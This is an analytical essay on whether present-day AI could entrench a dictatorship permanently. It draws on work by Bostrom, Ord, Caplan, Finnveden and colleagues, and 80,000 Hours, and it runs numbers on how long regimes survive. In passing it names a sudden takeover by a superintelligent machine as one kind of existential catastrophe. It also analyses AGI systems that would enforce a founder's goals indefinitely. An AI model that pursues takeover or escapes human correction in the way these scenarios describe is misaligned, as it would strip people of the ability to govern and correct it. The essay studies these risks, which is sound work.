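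A government could cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. Bostrom suggests that a stable global regime might block technological progress for ever, which he classes as permanent stagnation. Humanity might also develop very advanced technology but use it so badly that it achieved only a small part of what it could have. He counts this as existential only if it is "irremediable", meaning that nobody could feasibly fix it later.

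The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Ord's *The precipice* (2020) describes one form of it, an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord divides these dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them, according to an article on the EA Forum, a discussion site. A dictatorship that a minority imposes on everyone else is an "enforced" dystopia. If propaganda worked so well that most people wanted the regime, the dystopia would be "desired", and few people would be trying to end it.

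A global catastrophic risk is one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale, according to the book that includes the economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008). The damage doesn't have to be permanent, so a world dictatorship that collapsed after ten years would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

Philosophers also disagree about whether to judge a catastrophe by its eventual outcome or by the prospects at the time. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) examines this choice, among others. Suppose a world dictatorship has a 90% chance of lasting for ever but happens to collapse after 300 years. If only the outcome counts, it was never an existential catastrophe. If a large loss of expected value counts, the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took power, and humanity later got lucky. The second approach is more useful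 to people deciding what to prevent, because they cannot wait to see whether a regime lasts for ever.

### One country or the whole world

A dictatorship confined to one country would not meet any of these definitions, however long it lasted. If the Communist Party ruled China forever, the loss would be enormous, but China has about a sixth of the world's people, and the other five-sixths could still shape their future. The same EA Forum article describes North Korea as arguably a stable local dystopia, and a single country's regime could be at most that.

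80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, takes this possibility more seriously in its profile *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. It describes a scenario, "one country is lost", in which a government uses surveillance and AI to entrench itself indefinitely. The charity accepts that humanity would not lose all the value of its future, but thinks this may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to affect the long term, because a great power could also influence matters that concern everyone, such as who governs space.

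An entrenched regime could turn a national tragedy into an existential catastrophe only if it conquered or controlled most of the world, or prevented other countries from ever recovering from some other disaster. Stead and Hobbs set a similar threshold in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), reserving the term "extreme" for cases in which AI lets a small group severely disempower most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

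Nearly every country could also have its own dictator. No single regime would rule the world, but there might be no free country left from which freedom could spread. This outcome would require each dictatorship, or whatever replaced it, to remain undemocratic.

### How far history is from permanence

If a regime has the same chance *p* of falling every year, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Its half-life is the time by which it has an even chance of having fallen:

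half-life = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Yearly chance of falling | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 0.6% | Less than 1 in a billion trillion |
| 2.5% | 27 years | 8% | About 1 in 100 billion |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | About 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.07% | About 1,000 years | 93% | About 1 in 2 |

The first row is close to the record of autocracies since 1946. Halving a regime's annual risk of collapse would let it last about 13 years longer, but a 50% chance of lasting a millennium would require a risk about 70 times lower. Even monarchies, which had only about a 2% annual risk, would need a risk nearly 30 times lower.

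The measured effects of AI are far smaller than that. Even on the generous estimate based on facial recognition in China, AI lowers the yearly risk from 3.7% to 3.1%, a cut of about a sixth. To reach 0.07%, it would have to cut the risk by 98%.

Unbroken periods of undemocratic government last longer than single regimes, with a median of 23 or 28 years. That still corresponds to a 2.4% to 3% chance of ending each year. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly chance of ending would have to be around 35 to 43 times lower.

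But average rates are a poor guide to very unlikely outcomes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some new technology cuts a regime's yearly risk of falling to 0.01%, and that otherwise the risk stays at 2.5%. The regime's chance of lasting a thousand years is then about 0.9%, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case. Bostrom makes a related point about risk estimates: when someone calculates that a disaster has a tiny probability, the analysis is often more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. The historical record therefore cannot rule out permanent dictatorship, but anyone who fears it has to explain what would remove the dangers that rulers have always faced.

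### Why totalitarian states ended

Caplan's chapter is the best-known attempt to do this. It is about totalitarian states, which try to control every part of their subjects' lives rather than only excluding them from politics. In excerpts on Econlib (2005), he observes that the main ones did not last long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended in military defeat after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives and began to introduce a market economy. Caplan asks whether such regimes have to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

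Much of his answer concerns succession. The founders of a totalitarian state tend to be fanatics, but their successors may not be. According to an exchange on Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", and there is little hope of improvement until that generation has died.

Rival countries make it harder for a regime to keep its successors loyal. A totalitarian state must learn from freer, richer countries to keep up with them, but officials who see how people live there may stop believing in their own system. If the state shuts out foreign influence to protect that belief, it risks falling dangerously far behind. Caplan calls this the "totalitarian dilemma".

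A state with no rivals would not face this dilemma. A world government could be poor and backward without fearing invasion, and its officials would have nothing better to compare it with. Caplan therefore thinks the great political danger is movement towards world government, and the great technological danger is anything that solves the problem of succession. He warned on Econlib (2008) that turning to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could lead to something worse.

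Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall in that time, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He also gave estimates for a future with cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, which a government might use to breed obedient subjects. They are 3% if parents remain free to decide how to use the screening and 10% if the government regulates it extensively. He offered all these numbers as guesses, but his estimate is 250 times higher with one country than with no fall in the number of countries, which shows how much his fear depends on rival countries disappearing.

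Present-day AI could help a regime a little in choosing loyal successors. A language model could search thirty years of a rising official's messages for signs of doubt, but an ambitious official knows what his superiors want to read. Mikhail Gorbachev reached the top of the Soviet Communist Party by seeming to be a reliable member, and a model trained on his speeches would probably have classified him as one.

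AI might better protect officials from demoralising foreign influence. A government could use software like the Chinese contractor's news system to translate foreign science for its engineers while removing everything about how foreigners live. Fewer of its future leaders would then need to study abroad or read foreign newspapers. But leaders who relied on this filtered material might not notice their country falling behind.

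No existing model would let a ruler eliminate his foreign rivals, since they have AI too.

North Korea is the hardest case for Caplan's account. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, through two successions and next to a far richer democracy. Family succession may help, because a ruler can train his own son and has more reason to trust him. In the Econlib exchange, a participant named Alcorn objects that this leaves very few candidates, and that a brutal father may not have a brutal son. The Kims have held power for unusually long, but they are still more than nine centuries short of a thousand years.

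### Replacing the successor with a machine

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers a more radical answer to the succession problem, using artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do essentially all the mental work that people can. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed set of goals and build institutions that pursued them competently for millions or even trillions of years. 80,000 Hours calls the report the most extensive discussion it has seen of whether a ruler could entrench long-term control with AI.

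Their argument starts from the fact that computers can copy information almost perfectly. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted in a year, and a computer compares three copies every year and corrects any that differs from the other two. An error survives only if two copies fail in the same year, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. More copies would lower it further. People are much worse at preserving a founder's aims. If each generation of leaders kept 95% of the aims it inherited, only 13% of the original aims would remain after forty generations, or roughly a thousand years.

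Perfect storage isn't enough, because no founder can foresee every situation. Judges still argue about the intended meaning of old constitutions. An AGI that understood the founder's intentions could apply them to new cases, and many copies of it could check one another for drift. The AGI would also need the means to enforce its decisions, including control of weapons, factories and the supply of chips. There would also have to be no outside power strong enough to overthrow it. Finnveden and his co-authors imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to establish such an institution and give it the means to defend itself.

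| Requirement | How far present-day AI meets it |
|---|---|
| Store the founder's goals without error | Fully, and ordinary computers could already do it |
| Apply the goals to new situations | Only as advice, which people can ignore |
| Stay loyal for generations without human supervision | Not at all reliably |
| Replace soldiers, police and engineers | Only some of their desk work |
| Keep out every rival | Not at all |

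A dictator could train a chatbot on his speeches today and order his successors to obey it after his death. The chatbot would survive him, but it could not punish a general who ignored it or an engineer who edited it, so its instructions would have little force unless someone else enforced them.

Even with AGI, the ruler would have to decide whether to keep the power to change the system's goals. If he kept it, a rival or successor might use it. If he gave it up, he could never correct a mistake in his instructions or in how the system interpreted them. Many dictators would probably refuse to hand over so much control while they were alive, and they might leave it too late.

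Some writers who take lock-in seriously are also unsure about it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* says that one weak point in its author's case for the importance of this century is the idea that AI could produce societies stable for billions of years. That post relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, and the later report fills some of the gap. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* summarizes a paper on how events this century could have permanent effects. It lists AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the first immortal beings as possible causes. The paper's author says he is not very confident that such events will occur.

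80,000 Hours estimates the risk of permanent entrenchment over roughly the next century at about 0.3%. It multiplies a 25% chance that technology will make permanent entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone will then try it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed. The chance of success is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist. It is very unsure about all three inputs, and if the last one were 20%, the total would be about 1.3%.

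80,000 Hours also writes that most plausible routes to stable totalitarianism, and possibly all of them, depend on advanced AI. That supports the view that present-day AI could not make a regime permanent. One argument against that view is that autocracy lasted for thousands of years without computers. Individual rulers and dynasties often fell, but nearly everyone still lived under governments they could not vote out. According to figures from V-Dem, a research institute that 80,000 Hours cites, every country in the world was an autocracy before 1849.

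A world without democracy could therefore last a very long time even if no single regime did. But the old autocracies did not survive industrialisation, mass literacy and the spread of democratic ideas. A modern autocracy would have to keep the educated workforce that a modern economy needs and permanently prevent it from demanding a say in government. Present-day AI may help with this, but not so much that one could expect such control to last a thousand years.

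### Holding on until better AI arrives

Present-day AI might still contribute to a permanent dictatorship, though it could not secure one by itself. It might keep a regime in power until more capable AI arrived, which the regime might then be able to use to make itself impossible to overthrow.

How much they would help depends on how long it takes for the regime to fall. The table compares a regime that has a 5% chance of falling each year with one for which AI has halved that chance.

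| Years until the new AI arrives | Still in power at 5% a year | Still in power at 2.5% a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| 10 | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| 30 | 21% | 47% | 25 points |

This is a problem for anyone who expects very powerful AI soon. If it is two years away, as Amodei has suggested it might be, nearly all of today's autocracies will still be in power when it arrives, with or without AI surveillance. If it is decades away, present-day AI could make more difference, but there is also more time for something else to bring a regime down. Halving a regime's annual risk of falling would also be a much larger effect than anyone has measured. If the risk dropped from 3.7% to 3.1%, the chance of surviving ten years would rise only from 69% to 73%.

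A regime can also stay in power without gaining control of advanced AI. Mali's rulers could survive for another decade and still have no say over what American and Chinese companies build. 80,000 Hours points out that a regime would not have to invent the technology, because it could buy, copy or steal it. This might let a small dictatorship entrench itself at home, but it would not let the regime dominate countries that had the technology first.

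The argument is most worrying for countries that are likely to build or control the most advanced AI, especially the United States and China. The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 and would probably stay in power for the next decade even without language models. In the United States, much depends on whether courts, elections and a free press can still restrain the president when such AI arrives. A leader who had used existing AI to investigate opponents and replace reluctant officials might face much less resistance when he demanded control of a far more powerful system. Stead and Hobbs call Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War a "warning shot" for the dangers of concentrated power.

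Stead and Hobbs also warn, as Forethought does, that more advanced AI could end a ruler's dependence on officials, soldiers and workers. The danger is real, but it depends on AI that does not yet exist. If models never improved, a regime waiting for such AI would never get it. Present-day AI would only have prolonged the regime's rule, and its ruler would still face old age, rivals and disloyal soldiers.

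### Harm that builds up gradually

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another way less advanced AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms from AI build up and interact. These harms, which include manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of trust and rights, weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

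Censorship and surveillance could plausibly do this kind of damage. Suppose officials in one country use AI to delete early reports of a deadly new disease because the reports look like criticism of the local government. By the time the disease crosses the border, propaganda has taught people in neighbouring countries to distrust official warnings, and their governments are blaming each other for the outbreak. None of these problems would be catastrophic alone, but together they could turn a manageable epidemic into a disaster.

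Bostrom's 2002 paper also included "whimpers", his word for cases in which an advanced civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses what people value. He noted that early choices might put humanity on a path it could not later leave, so a slow process could still need urgent attention.

A simple example illustrates what it would take for autocracies to accumulate. Suppose that 2% of democracies become autocracies each year and 2% of autocracies become democracies. In the long run, half of all countries will be autocracies, which is close to today's share according to V-Dem. In general, the long-run share of autocracies is the rate at which democracies become autocracies divided by the sum of the two rates.

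If AI halved the rate at which autocracies become democracies, the share of countries that are autocracies would eventually rise from a half to two-thirds. That would be a terrible loss of freedom, but some autocracies would still become democracies every year. If the rate fell to 0.1% a year, about 95% of countries would eventually be autocracies. Autocracy would become universal and permanent only if the rate fell to zero.

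The two rates could also affect each other, which would strengthen Kasirzadeh's argument. Democracies shelter exiles, publish news that autocracies censor and develop tools for getting past firewalls. If there were fewer democracies, people in autocracies would have less help, and the rate of escape might fall further. Caplan's totalitarian dilemma would also weaken, because officials would see fewer countries where people lived better.

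Kasirzadeh's argument explains how the harm could grow, but it does not establish that the harm would become irreversible. Societies have recovered from world wars, genocides and famines, and Bostrom describes the worst of these as "mere ripples" in the longer history of humanity. Repression can also provoke a backlash, as China's pandemic controls did. Showing that accumulated harm would be existential would require identifying a point beyond which societies no longer recover, and no one has found such a point for surveillance or censorship. The argument is a good reason to study how the harms of AI combine, but it does not show that permanent dictatorship is likely.

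### Whether permanence should be the test

A regime can do immense, irreversible harm even if it does not last. 80,000 Hours notes that the Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years of rule. It estimates that the worst atrocities by totalitarian regimes in the twentieth century, including the Holocaust, the Ukrainian famine and China's Great Leap Forward, killed tens of millions of people and perhaps more than 100 million. Every regime responsible for those atrocities has since fallen or changed greatly.

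On this view, asking whether a dictatorship would be permanent gets the priorities wrong. Xinjiang's police platform helped send thousands of people to internment camps in a single week, and those people had reason to object to AI surveillance however long the Communist Party stays in power. An extra 13 years of brutal government could span someone's whole childhood, or a prison sentence they may not survive. Bostrom agrees that an endurable disaster can still be unacceptable.

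His work also contains the strongest case for treating permanent disasters separately. If Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be about 10¹⁶ future lives of a hundred years each. Reducing the risk of losing them all by one millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. By that calculation, even a tiny chance that present-day AI leads to permanent world tyranny could matter more than all the harm the technology does in the meantime.

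The calculation rests on simplifying assumptions that Bostrom acknowledges, including that future lives count as much as present ones and that their value can be added up. The result also depends heavily on probabilities that nobody can estimate. If existing surveillance tools raise the chance of losing those 10¹⁶ lives by one in a billion, the expected loss is ten million lives, but if the increase is one in a trillion, it is ten thousand. No evidence about cameras in China or phone interception in Mali could show which probability is right.

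The choice of test changes what people would work on. Someone who cared only about permanence would concentrate on advanced AI, rivalry between the great powers and the design of international institutions, and might ignore a poor country whose government was unlikely to dominate anyone else. Someone who cared about people now living under autocracy would put more effort into VPNs, help for exiles and limits on the sale of surveillance equipment. Their priorities would overlap more in a powerful democracy. A law that stopped the US government from using AI to build files on its critics would protect those critics now and leave more people free to object if a later president tried to take control of more powerful AI.
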